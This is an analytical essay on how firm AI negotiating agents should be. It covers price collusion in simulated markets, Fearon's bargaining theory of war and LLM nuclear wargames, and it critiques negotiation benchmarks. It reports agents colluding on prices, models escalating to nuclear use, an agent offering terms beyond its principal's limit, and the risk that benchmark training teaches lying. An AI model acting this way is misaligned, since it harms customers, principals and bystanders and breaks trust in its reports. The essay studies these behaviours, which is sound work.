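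Removing what first pushed prices up may not bring them back down. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), three of five two-seller markets settled into collusion, and prices in the other two were above the monopoly price. Replacing a seller with a fresh agent raised prices further. In a separate market with five buyers and five sellers, the sellers kept their price for ten more simulated hours after the researchers removed the pressure to make profits. Sellers with wiped memories did the same, since they could read past prices in the public record. This result is weaker evidence about ordinary markets because each seller had only one lot to sell an hour and so gained nothing by undercutting.

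An evaluator therefore has to know who is outside the talks and whether a deal would help or harm them. Patients can be harmed if a hospital pay dispute isn't settled, while customers can be harmed if two shops agree on prices.

### What nobody has measured yet

Keppo and colleagues point out that companies have only recently begun to let language models set prices, so there are no large-scale public data. Bargaining has a similar gap: logs of AI negotiations record offers and deals, but not what happened to people affected by the talks, such as the passengers.

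Gruber and Kleiner's method would work for AI agents if someone linked each negotiation to the people it affected. According to Liang and Xu, Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. A company like that could randomly give some of its agents firmer instructions than others. It would record how often and how long talks stalled, and then whether shelves went empty, suppliers cut jobs or customers paid more. Comparing the results with contracts that human buyers negotiated would show whether the agents had added to the harm or taken over disputes that would have happened anyway.

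Detecting rare harms takes very large samples. To detect a rise in deaths like the one in New York by the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 24,000 patients admitted during disputes and as many at other times. A trial with a few hundred negotiations would probably not detect a rare harm, even if it was real.

They would also need to know whether talks would fail at the same time. When one New York hospital had a strike, patients could go to others nearby, and admissions across the region did not fall. Anthropic found that copies of a model tend to make the same choices in the same situation. If one model bargained for every hospital in a region and rejected the same offer as too low, the talks could all fail in the same week, leaving patients nowhere else to go.

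## Why firmness is more dangerous in a crisis

If Ana's delegate asks too much and Ben walks away, Ana still has her bicycle and the shop's offer, but two armed states that fail to agree may go to war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models may still shape the assessments and options that reach leaders. A model that learned to hold out for a better price could therefore advise a government on whether to compromise in a crisis.

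### Why some deal nearly always beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why wars happen when both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 100 points to each. If they fight, A has a *p*% chance of winning all of it, but the fighting itself loses A *a* points and B *b* points. War is worth *p* − *a* to A and 100 − *p* − *b* to B, and these are their walk-away points. Any split that gives A between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b* is better than war for both.

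With even odds and costs of 10 each, both sides prefer any split giving A between 40 and 60 to war. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide what is at stake, or make up the difference with money or another issue. He thinks both are usually true, and gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight.

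The first reason is private information. Suppose A can seize as much of the territory as it likes, and B must accept the loss or fight. If A knew that war would cost B 10, it would take just under 60 and B would accept. But suppose A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20. Taking 50 is safe. Taking 55 starts a war if B's cost is below 5, but earns A 51.25 on average. A therefore does best to take 55, running a 25% risk of war for an average gain of 1.25 points.

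B could announce that it will fight, but it would say so even if it were bluffing. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

Evidence may not help either. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan knew far more about its own army's abilities, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Ana doesn't have this problem, because she can show Ben the shop's offer without making it worth any less.

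The second reason is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. Suppose A and B divide 100 points every year, and each values a year's points at 90% of the previous year's, so the points from all years are worth 1,000 today. A has a 20% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance from next year on. Each side would lose 100 points in a war.

If B attacks now, it expects 700 and A expects 100. Both would do better with a permanent split of 75 a year for B and 25 for A, worth 750 to B and 250 to A. But next year A will be strong enough to demand 70 a year, and no court can make it keep a promise to take less. Even if A gave B everything this year, waiting would be worth only 370 to B, so B attacks.

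A large advantage from striking first causes a similar problem. In the even contest where each side loses 10 points by fighting, suppose the side that attacks first wins 65% of the time. Each side then needs at least 55 points to make peace worthwhile, and no split of 100 gives both that much. Fearon doubts that this has caused wars by itself, but he thinks it makes other causes more dangerous by narrowing the range of deals.

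### What changes from a price negotiation

After a failed sale, Ana and Ben are roughly where they started, and Ana can write to Ben again next week. A war destroys part of what the two states were dividing, and nobody can undo a nuclear attack. Most of the harm falls on people who had no say, as in the strikes described earlier but on a far larger scale. Neither state can bargain with someone else instead. A company's agent might accept a few lost deals to build a reputation with later customers, but a state that loses a nuclear war may have no later disputes in which a reputation would help.

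Higher costs may make negotiators more careful, but in Fearon's model they also make pushing more rewarding, because a side that fears war more will give up more to avoid it. The table shows A's best demand when every cost is four times as high.

| | Lower costs | Higher costs |
|---|---|---|
| War costs A | 10 | 40 |
| War costs B (A knows only the range) | 0 to 20 | 0 to 80 |
| A's best demand | 55 | 70 |
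| Chance of war | 25% | 25% |
| A's average gain over the safe demand of 50 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Average loss to both sides from war | 3 | 12.5 |

The chance of war stays the same, but the reward for taking the risk and the losses from war both quadruple. If A's losses rose to 40 and B's stayed the same, A would take the safe 50 and never fight. Higher losses make a state cautious when that state bears most of them, but in a nuclear crisis both sides bear them.

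### Brinkmanship and public promises

No sane government would start a nuclear war over a minor territory, so a threat to do so is hard to believe. Schelling's answer was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government puts its forces on alert or sends ships into contested water, which creates some risk that war will start without anyone choosing it. Deliberately creating such a risk is called brinkmanship.

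Suppose one state would lose 20 points if it lost a dispute, its rival would lose 30, and each would lose 1,000 in a war. The first state will tolerate a risk of war of up to 2% and its rival up to 3%, so as the risk rises, the first state gives way at 2%. A firmer delegate would hold out longer and win more disputes, but a hundred crises that each reached a 2% risk would have an 87% chance of producing at least one war.

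Leaders can also make a threat believable by making it in public, because backing down would then hurt them politically. Fearon called this political damage an *audience cost* and modelled it in a 1994 article on domestic audiences and international disputes. In his model, audience costs grow as the crisis becomes more public. The side whose leader would face the higher audience cost is less likely to back down, and after a certain point neither side will.

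Audience costs can eliminate every deal that both sides prefer to war. Suppose war is worth 40 points to each side, and both leaders have publicly sworn to accept no less than 55. If a leader loses 20 points for breaking that promise, any split leaves at least one of them with less than 35. That leader prefers war, although both would have accepted an even split before they spoke. An AI delegate doesn't answer to voters, but it could draft the speech in which its government makes such a promise.

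### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this with a wargame in which models ran invented countries. According to a policy brief by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024), all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The model that escalated most was the only one not trained on human feedback.

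In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players announced an intention and then chose actions at the same time, which could differ from what they had announced. The players had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons (smaller ones meant for military targets) in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

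Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2 the most. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But Payne notes that the deadlines came with particular scenarios. One included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and another a warning of the government's destruction, so time pressure may not fully explain the change.

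Payne also built accidents into the game. Nuclear-level actions had a 5 to 15% chance of turning into something more extreme, and only the player affected knew it was an accident. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 made a choice that was already extreme and an accident escalated it to all-out war, which is the kind of risk Schelling described.

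The rules gave the models little reason to concede. The side that escalated further gained territory at the other's expense, and a side that gained enough territory won the game. Apart from a rule that ended the game if both sides launched everything, destruction mattered mainly because it weakened a player's forces. The game had no equivalent of Fearon's range of deals that leave both sides better off than war.

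In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describe a wargame between two AI-run states with a border dispute. The states had no stated goals and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, and did so again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

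League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they can't say whether the missing goals or the freely written moves explain why their first two results differed from Payne's. They also cite Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who blame training text that dwells on coercion and deterrence. Still, the change in instructions should worry anyone who lets principals decide how firm a delegate is, because "resolve it on our terms" is close to what Ana means by "get me the best price".

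Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent or scoring. They asked each model to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by experts, five times each, with different countries in the deciding role. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. No model recommended nuclear use more than 1.9% of the time.

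The 1.9% figure is much lower than Payne's 95%, but the two measure different things. If each of two players had a 1.9% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 20 turns, more than half of the games would include nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues also found that all five runs gave the same answer on only 43% of escalation prompts, so a single answer is a poor guide to what a model will advise next time.

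The wording and language of a prompt can also affect how far models escalate. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion, though "escalation" there included harsh rhetoric and economic pressure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the effect of the prompt's language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when prompted in Japanese than in English.

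None of these simulations can show how likely a real crisis is to end in war. No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers have no real case to compare the simulations with. The models may also treat a game differently from a request for advice. Several models in the Japanese study refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, and the researchers got answers by presenting the decision as a move in an academic game. The simulations don't show what leaders would do with a model's advice either.

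### Making failure cheaper without making delegates softer

A government may not want a softer delegate, because its rival could exploit one. Some researchers therefore propose keeping the bargaining as firm as before and changing what happens when it fails.

In the earlier game, a firm delegate gets 70 points to a flexible one's 30, and two flexible delegates get 50 each. Suppose now that when both are firm, war follows and each side loses 100 points. The two governments agree that failed talks will instead lead to something less harmful, such as a supervised clash between unmanned drones in which each side loses 10. The result depends on how the delegates interpret this agreement.

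| | Delegates that are firm | Talks that fail | Each side's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure means war | 13% | 1.8% | 47.3 |
| Failure means drones, and delegates bargain accordingly | 33% | 11% | 43.3 |
| Failure means drones, but delegates bargain as if it meant war | 13% | 1.8% | 48.9 |

Making failure less harmful backfires if the delegates respond by becoming firmer, because talks then fail six times as often. If the delegates bargain as before, both governments do better when talks fail and no worse when they succeed. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) called this kind of change a *safe Pareto improvement*. It is safe because both governments can be sure of doing at least as well as before without predicting how their delegates will bargain.

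A *surrogate goal* applies the same idea to threats. Suppose a criminal threatens to erase a hospital's patient records unless the hospital's AI agent pays. The hospital could build the agent to care as much about an empty file as about the records, and to pay as much to save it. If the criminal threatens the empty file instead and the talks fail, no patient is harmed.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that this doesn't make the threatener worse off, unlike a commitment never to give in. It also stresses that the agent's concern must be credible. In the version it studies, the agent responds to the original threat as before, so the hospital loses little if the criminal ignores the empty file. The criminal would still need some reason to switch, perhaps a lighter punishment.

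The delegates can also bargain as usual and then replace a wasteful result with one that is better for both, an approach that *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls renegotiation.

Trust is the hardest part between states. Under the drone agreement, a government that secretly told its delegate to be firm every time would average 59.3 points instead of 48.9. If both governments did this, every talk would fail. The agreement therefore needs delegates whose instructions the other side can inspect, which may be easier with software than with diplomats. The contest that replaces war must also be acceptable to whoever loses. In the dispute with even odds and costs of 10, where war is worth 40 to each side, a drone contest for the whole territory would leave the loser with nothing, so the loser would have a good reason to fight.

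### Testing whether commercial firmness carries over

The crisis studies don't compare models trained to bargain over prices with models that weren't, so they can't show whether firmness learned in commerce carries over to crises. The closest evidence is an earlier tournament in which Payne and a colleague had models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when that hurt its results. Payne sees striking parallels with the nuclear games, although those used newer models. But GPT-5.2 behaved differently under deadlines, which suggests that a model's behavior in one setting may not predict its behavior in another.

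A direct test would compare four copies of one model. Researchers would train one copy on ordinary sales with rewards for a high price, and a second on similar sales with rewards for closing feasible deals. They would train a third on sales in which the consequences of failure varied and were sometimes disastrous, and give the fourth no extra training. All four would then face the same dispute, with the same payoffs, described once as a price negotiation and once as a border crisis.

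League and Dawson propose running one fixed model through one scenario a few hundred times, with and without a stated goal, and with moves it either writes or picks from a menu. The trained copies could go through the same conditions. If the copy rewarded for high prices took greater risks than the untrained one in the border crisis, its firmness would have carried over from bargaining over prices. If the difference disappeared as the cost of war rose, the copy would be responding to the stakes, and stating them clearly might be enough. If the difference remained for that copy but did not appear in the one trained on varied costs, developers would have a reason to include disastrous failures in commercial training.

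Detecting a rise in nuclear threats or use from 15% to 20% of answers would take roughly 900 independent runs per copy in each condition. The researchers would also need to measure both how often war broke out and how much risk each copy took, because a copy that ran a 2% risk of war in every crisis would get through a test of ten crises without a war 82% of the time.

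## How to score firmness

A developer training or choosing a negotiating agent has to turn the results of many negotiations into a score, and the choice of score largely determines how firm the winning agent will be. The simplest example is the seller who names one final price for an item worth nothing to the seller and anywhere from 0 to 100 to the buyer. Suppose a soft delegate asks 20, a moderate one asks 50 and a hard one asks 80.

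| | Soft | Middling | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that end in a deal | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Seller's gain per closed deal | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Average joint welfare | 48 | 37.5 | 18 |
| Seller's average gain | 16 | 25 | 16 |
| Buyer's average gain | 32 | 12.5 | 2 |

The middling delegate earns the seller the most, but none of these three measures ranks it first. The agreement rate ranks the soft delegate first because giving in closes more deals, and joint welfare ranks it first too. Gain per closed deal ranks the hard delegate first because it leaves out the 80% of talks in which that delegate failed to reach a deal.

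Joint welfare can also hide exploitation. It is 50 both when the seller's delegate gives the item away and when the delegate tricks every buyer into revealing his limit and then charges exactly that.

### The price each score rewards

In this example we can work out which price each score favours.

| What the test scores | Price that scores best |
|---|---|
| Share of talks that end in a deal | 0 |
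| Joint welfare | 0 |
| Seller's average share of the available surplus | 37 |
| Seller's average gain | 50 |
| Seller's gain per closed deal | just under 100 |

The two middle rows reward different prices, although they look like the same measure. Averaging shares gives a sale to a buyer whose limit is 40 the same weight as a sale to one whose limit is 90. Cheap sales therefore matter more, and the delegate scores better by lowering its price to make them.

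A more general score adds up three things: the principal's gain, the counterpart's gain multiplied by a weight *λ* (lambda), and a penalty *e* for each impasse. On a scale from 0 to 1, a price *p* leads to a sale with probability 1 − *p*. Buyers who accept have values between *p* and 1, so they gain (1 − *p*)/2 on average. Talks fail with probability *p*. The score is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*) + *λ*(1 − *p*)²/2 − *ep*

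Suppose the seller raises the price slightly. Buyers who still accept pay more, which helps the seller and costs them the same amount, counted at *λ*. Each lost sale costs the seller the price, plus the penalty. Buyers who drop out lose almost nothing, because the price was already at their limit. At the best price the two effects balance:

(1 − *λ*)(1 − *p*) = *p* + *e*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 − *λ* − *e*)/(2 − *λ*)

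If *λ* and *e* add up to 1 or more, the best price is 0. If both are 0, the best price is 1/2, which is what a seller who cares only about money would charge. If *λ* = 0 and *e* = 0.2, it is 0.4, which matches the price of 40 in the bus-part example, where the city charged 20 for each failed sale. The next table shows the effect of different values of *λ* when *e* is 0, using the 0 to 100 scale again.

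| Weight on the buyer's gain (*λ*) | Best price | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 1/4 | 43 | 24.5 | 16.3 |
| 1/2 | 33 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 3/4 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the delegate gives the buyer's gain a quarter of the weight it gives the seller's, the seller loses 2% and the buyer's gain rises by almost a third. At half weight, the seller loses 11% and the two sides gain equally. At full weight, the delegate gives the item away, so few sellers would hire it.

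The penalty for failed sales needs a safeguard. If the shop would pay 40 for the item and the test counted each failed sale as a loss of 70, the best-scoring price would be 35, and the seller would get 5 less from each deal than from the shop. Evaluators should therefore never let a better score justify a deal below the seller's walk-away point.

### Who might choose the weights

Ana might want a positive *λ* because Ben is a neighbour, or because she hopes to sell him something else. A developer whose agents serve both sides has a different reason to want one, since people who buy as often as they sell gain when every delegate asks for less. A landlord does not gain, and could move to a rival developer whose agent uses a *λ* of zero. Developers are limited by how much their customers will give up, so the small weights in the table are the easiest to defend.

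The penalty combines Ana's own loss from a failed sale with the losses to outsiders. Ana knows her own loss, such as another week of answering messages. A public authority or a marketplace would have to set the part for outsiders, and could base it on measurements like those of the nurses' strikes. If the deal itself hurts outsiders, as price-fixing does, *e* should be negative. Measurements can't determine *λ*, because *λ* expresses what Ana's delegate owes Ben.

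Outsiders also can't infer the weights from the price. A delegate that asks 33 may give the buyer half weight, or it may give him no weight and count each failed sale as a loss of 33.

### What TERMS-Bench found

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TERMS-Bench, whose simulated buyer appeared earlier, to find out why an agent does badly as well as whether it closes deals. The agent bargains over one price with a program that has a hidden *type*, made up of its walk-away point, its urgency and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). A language model writes the program's messages but cannot change its offers.

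The program has six versions, and the agent cannot tell which one it faces. Four combine a stronger or weaker reaction to the agent's moves with messages that either reflect the program's stance or reveal nothing. Another makes noisy offers, and the last plays hardball. Each agent bargains 1,800 times, and no deal is possible in a third of those cases.

The designers know all the program's rules, so they can calculate a reference optimum. They work backwards from the last round to find the move that would earn the most on average, given what the program has revealed so far. This policy is best only against this program. Some agents that knew the hidden type slightly beat it because the calculation uses a coarse grid.

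Zhang and colleagues tested 13 language models and three simple programs that concede a fixed percentage of the remaining distance with each offer. The table gives some results for cases where a deal was feasible.

| Agent | Feasible deals closed | Average share of surplus | Share per closed deal | Share of the reference optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 70% | 76% |
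| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 72% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 61% | 67% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 52% | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 36% | 22% |
| Fixed 30% concession | 99.9% | 39% | 39% | 43% |
| Fixed 1% concession | 92.2% | 27% | 30% | 31% |

Twelve of the 13 models closed at least 95% of feasible deals, so the agreement rate hardly separates them. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro has the highest rate, but a program that always concedes 30% matches it. GLM-5.1 leads on share per closed deal, and Claude Opus 4.6 leads on average share, though by less than the margin of error. The program that conceded 1% at a time earned less than the one that conceded 30%, so maximum firmness did not earn the most here either.

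When no deal was feasible, the 13 models together made only one bad agreement in 7,800 negotiations. An agent can avoid a bad deal by walking away or by haggling until the counterpart leaves, so Zhang and colleagues recorded who ended the talks. GLM-5.1 bargained hard when a deal was feasible but sometimes offered or accepted terms beyond its limit when none was. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit. An agent's toughness on price is therefore a poor guide to whether it will respect its principal's limit.

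All 13 models did worse, by about one to six percentage points of the surplus, when the program's messages reflected its real stance than when they revealed nothing. Zhang and colleagues think friendly messages led the agents to concede too much, while pressure made their behavior brittle. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the odds a perfect reasoner would assign to each hidden type closed only 1% of its gap to the reference optimum.

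TERMS-Bench gives no weight to the counterpart's gain or to outsiders, which is equivalent to setting *λ* and *e* to zero. That suits someone who thinks a delegate should consider only its principal's interests. A developer who disagrees could still use the benchmark, because its logs include the counterpart's walk-away point, which is enough to calculate the counterpart's gain.

An agent can get better terms without closing fewer deals. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent dealt with several buyers at once and could send only a limited number of messages. Among general-purpose models, those that closed more deals usually took a smaller share of the surplus. GPT-5.1 closed 68.0% of deals and took 18% of the surplus. A smaller model trained for the task closed 82.8% and took 70%, though it was tested on the same kind of cases it had trained on. Evaluators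 need both measures to identify an agent that does well on both, and they can combine them in one score.

### What AgoraBench rewards

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Aghazada et al., 2026) took its weights from a survey. Its benchmark, AgoraBench, has a buyer's agent bargain with a seller's agent over products such as cameras and wine. It covers nine market settings, including monopoly, payment in instalments and a seller with a bad reputation. The seller always opens above the buyer's limit.

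The buyer's score, called MERIT, has three parts, each of which is at most 1:

- *Consumer surplus* is the buyer's saving below its limit, divided by the gap between that limit and the seller's cost.
- *Negotiation power* is the discount from the seller's opening price, divided by the gap between that price and the seller's cost.
- *Acquisition ratio* measures how similar the purchase is to the item the buyer wanted, by comparing numerical representations of the two. It is 1 for the exact item.

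Oh and colleagues collected 180 survey responses, 20 for each of nine products. Each participant compared 20 pairs of negotiations from the buyer's side. The fitted weights were 1.01, 0.88 and 1.10, so the highest possible score is about 3. The combined score predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.80, against 0.68 for profit alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Failed talks score zero, so the target is much softer than the weights suggest. Suppose a buyer would pay up to 500 dollars for a camera that cost the seller 400, and the seller opens at 550. Paying 500 gains the buyer nothing, yet it scores 1.40 because the buyer got a discount and the right camera. Paying 450 scores 2.20. Losing a deal at 450 therefore lowers the score as much as a price rise of about 137 dollars would.

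Suppose the seller has offered 450 and the buyer's agent thinks it can get 425 by holding out. If only money counts, holding out is worth the risk when the chance of losing the deal is below one in three. Under MERIT, that chance must be below 15%. The survey compared prices and products, which gives little basis for penalizing a lost deal so heavily. When both negotiations in a pair are about the same camera, they have the same acquisition ratio, so it cannot affect the choice.

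Oh and colleagues also put the scoring formula into the agents' prompts. When buying single products, Gemini 1.5 Pro then closed 99.8% of deals, up from 76.0%. Its score per closed deal rose only from about 1.78 to 1.84, so nearly all of the improvement came from closing more deals, as we would expect given the penalty. Newer models already closed about 96% of deals without the formula, and adding it mostly improved their terms.

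Another comparison shows how a score per closed deal can mislead. With the newer models, a buyer that raised its offer evenly from 50% to 100% of its budget, whatever the seller did, closed only 36.2% of single-product deals. The same models closed 96.4% without the schedule. Over all talks, the buyer scored 1.00 with the schedule and 1.58 without it. Dividing by the deal rate reverses the order, giving about 2.75 per closed deal with the schedule and 1.64 without it.

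MERIT also doesn't measure honesty. Most of the settings allow either side to mislead the other, and buyers scored about 0.1 higher in those settings than in the plain one. Oh and colleagues warn that training agents to succeed under such rules could teach them to lie. An evaluator could check for lies separately and exclude gains that depend on them.

### A firmness profile

An average score over many situations doesn't show whether an agent is firm in the right ones. In TERMS-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth when only the hardest 20% of feasible cases were counted. A *firmness profile* describes how firm an agent should be in each kind of situation, so evaluators can test each kind separately.

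| Situation | Wanted response | Test |
|---|---|---|
| New information, such as a cracked frame | Move the price by roughly what the fact is worth | Run the same talks with and without the fact |
| The counterpart matches a concession | Keep conceding at a similar pace | Compare a counterpart that returns every concession with one that returns a quarter |
| An extreme opening offer | Keep the same target | Randomly assign openings to counterparts with the same limit |
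| Mere pressure, such as an unsupported "final offer" | Concede nothing for the words alone | Keep the counterpart's offers the same and change only its wording |
| No feasible deal | Leave without waiting for the counterpart to do so | Include limits that miss each other narrowly, and record who ended the talks |
| The edge of the mandate | Ask the principal, and never cross the floor | Make offers just above and just below each limit |
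| High costs to outsiders | Give more ground within the mandate | Vary the cost of failure and the evidence for it |

An agent's response to new information is the easiest part of firmness to score. Suppose buyers' limits are equally likely to be anywhere from 200 to 300 dollars. If the shop offers Ana 200 for the bicycle, her best final price is 250. If the shop raises its offer to 240, her best price becomes 270. A delegate that stays at 250 is rigid, while one that raises its price by the full 40 has overreacted. The test should also include facts that don't matter, such as the shop repainting its door, to catch agents that change their price whenever anything happens.

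AgoraBench offers a starting point for testing how agents respond to extreme openings. Sellers of the same camera opened at either 550 or 520 dollars, and three Gemini models paid 5 to 15 dollars less after the lower opening, so between 18% and 49% of the difference in openings reached the final price. Some of this effect probably came from the sellers' later offers, which also started lower, so a cleaner test would script those offers. In real markets a high opening can be a sign that the seller's minimum price is high, so an agent should sometimes respond to it a little, but it should barely respond when researchers assign openings at random.

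Pressure is harder to isolate because it can include a factual claim, such as "I have been offered another bicycle for 230." The delegate should ask for evidence, and the test should count a concession as a mistake only if the counterpart provides none. TERMS-Bench already separates the counterpart's words from its prices, so researchers could word the same offers politely or threateningly.

To check whether a delegate stays within its mandate, evaluators should look at its proposals as well as its final deals, because offering to sell for 190 breaks a floor of 200 even if the buyer says no. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), which re-examined an earlier test of negotiations among several parties, counts these proposals as "wrong deals". It also found that software bugs had caused most of the apparent leaks of private information, so evaluators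 should check for bugs before blaming the model.

The bus-part prices show how far a delegate should lower its price when outsiders would really be harmed. But if a delegate lowers its price whenever a buyer mentions suffering passengers, many buyers will mention them, whether or not the harm is real. Some test cases should therefore include buyers who invent such harms.

A delegate that sells below its floor should fail outright, however well it does elsewhere. Evaluators can report the other scores separately, or weight them by how often principals meet each situation. They can't expect a delegate to close every feasible deal in any of these situations, because some deals will fail whenever both sides hide their limits.

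Even a good profile covers only part of what a principal wants. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, which included haggling with suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 bargained best but ended the year with middling assets, while GPT-5.6 Sol ended with the most. A shopkeeper choosing an agent should also look at the whole year's result.

### The objection that weights are political

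A test of firmness has a target firmness even if its weights aren't explicit. If it scores only the principal's gain, it sets the counterpart's weight to zero, and if it counts deals, it rewards giving the item away. The weights *λ* and *e* do divide money between people, and critics can object that researchers have no authority to set them, but stating the weights lets people dispute the choice.

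Some conclusions also hold whatever the weights are. The hard delegate from the start of this section never scores higher than the middling one as long as *λ* and *e* are not negative, so the weights only affect the choice between the soft and middling delegates. With no penalty for impasse, the middling delegate scores higher than the soft one if the buyer's gain counts for less than about 46% as much as the seller's. An evaluator can publish that threshold and let readers apply their own weight.

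Most of the profile depends even less on the weights. If the shop raises its offer from 200 to 240, Ana's best price rises from 250 to 270 when Ben's interests get no weight, and from 233 to 260 when they get half weight. Her delegate should raise its price either way, so people who disagree about *λ* can still agree that a delegate fails if it doesn't.

A survey could help in choosing *λ*, but not in the form Oh and colleagues used, because they asked people to take the buyer's side. Participants would have to judge each deal without knowing which side they would be on. Even then, a majority's opinion would not settle what a delegate owes its principal.

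Several parties could set the weights instead. Ana would choose *λ* for her own sale within a range the developer publishes, and a public authority would set *e* where failure hurts outsiders. The developer would still have to pick a default for people who don't choose, and its interests may differ from theirs. A company that sells agents to landlords has a commercial reason to set *λ* to zero, while a marketplace that earns a commission on every sale has a reason to set *e* too high. Anyone who publishes a ranking of negotiating agents should therefore say who set the weights and how they are paid.
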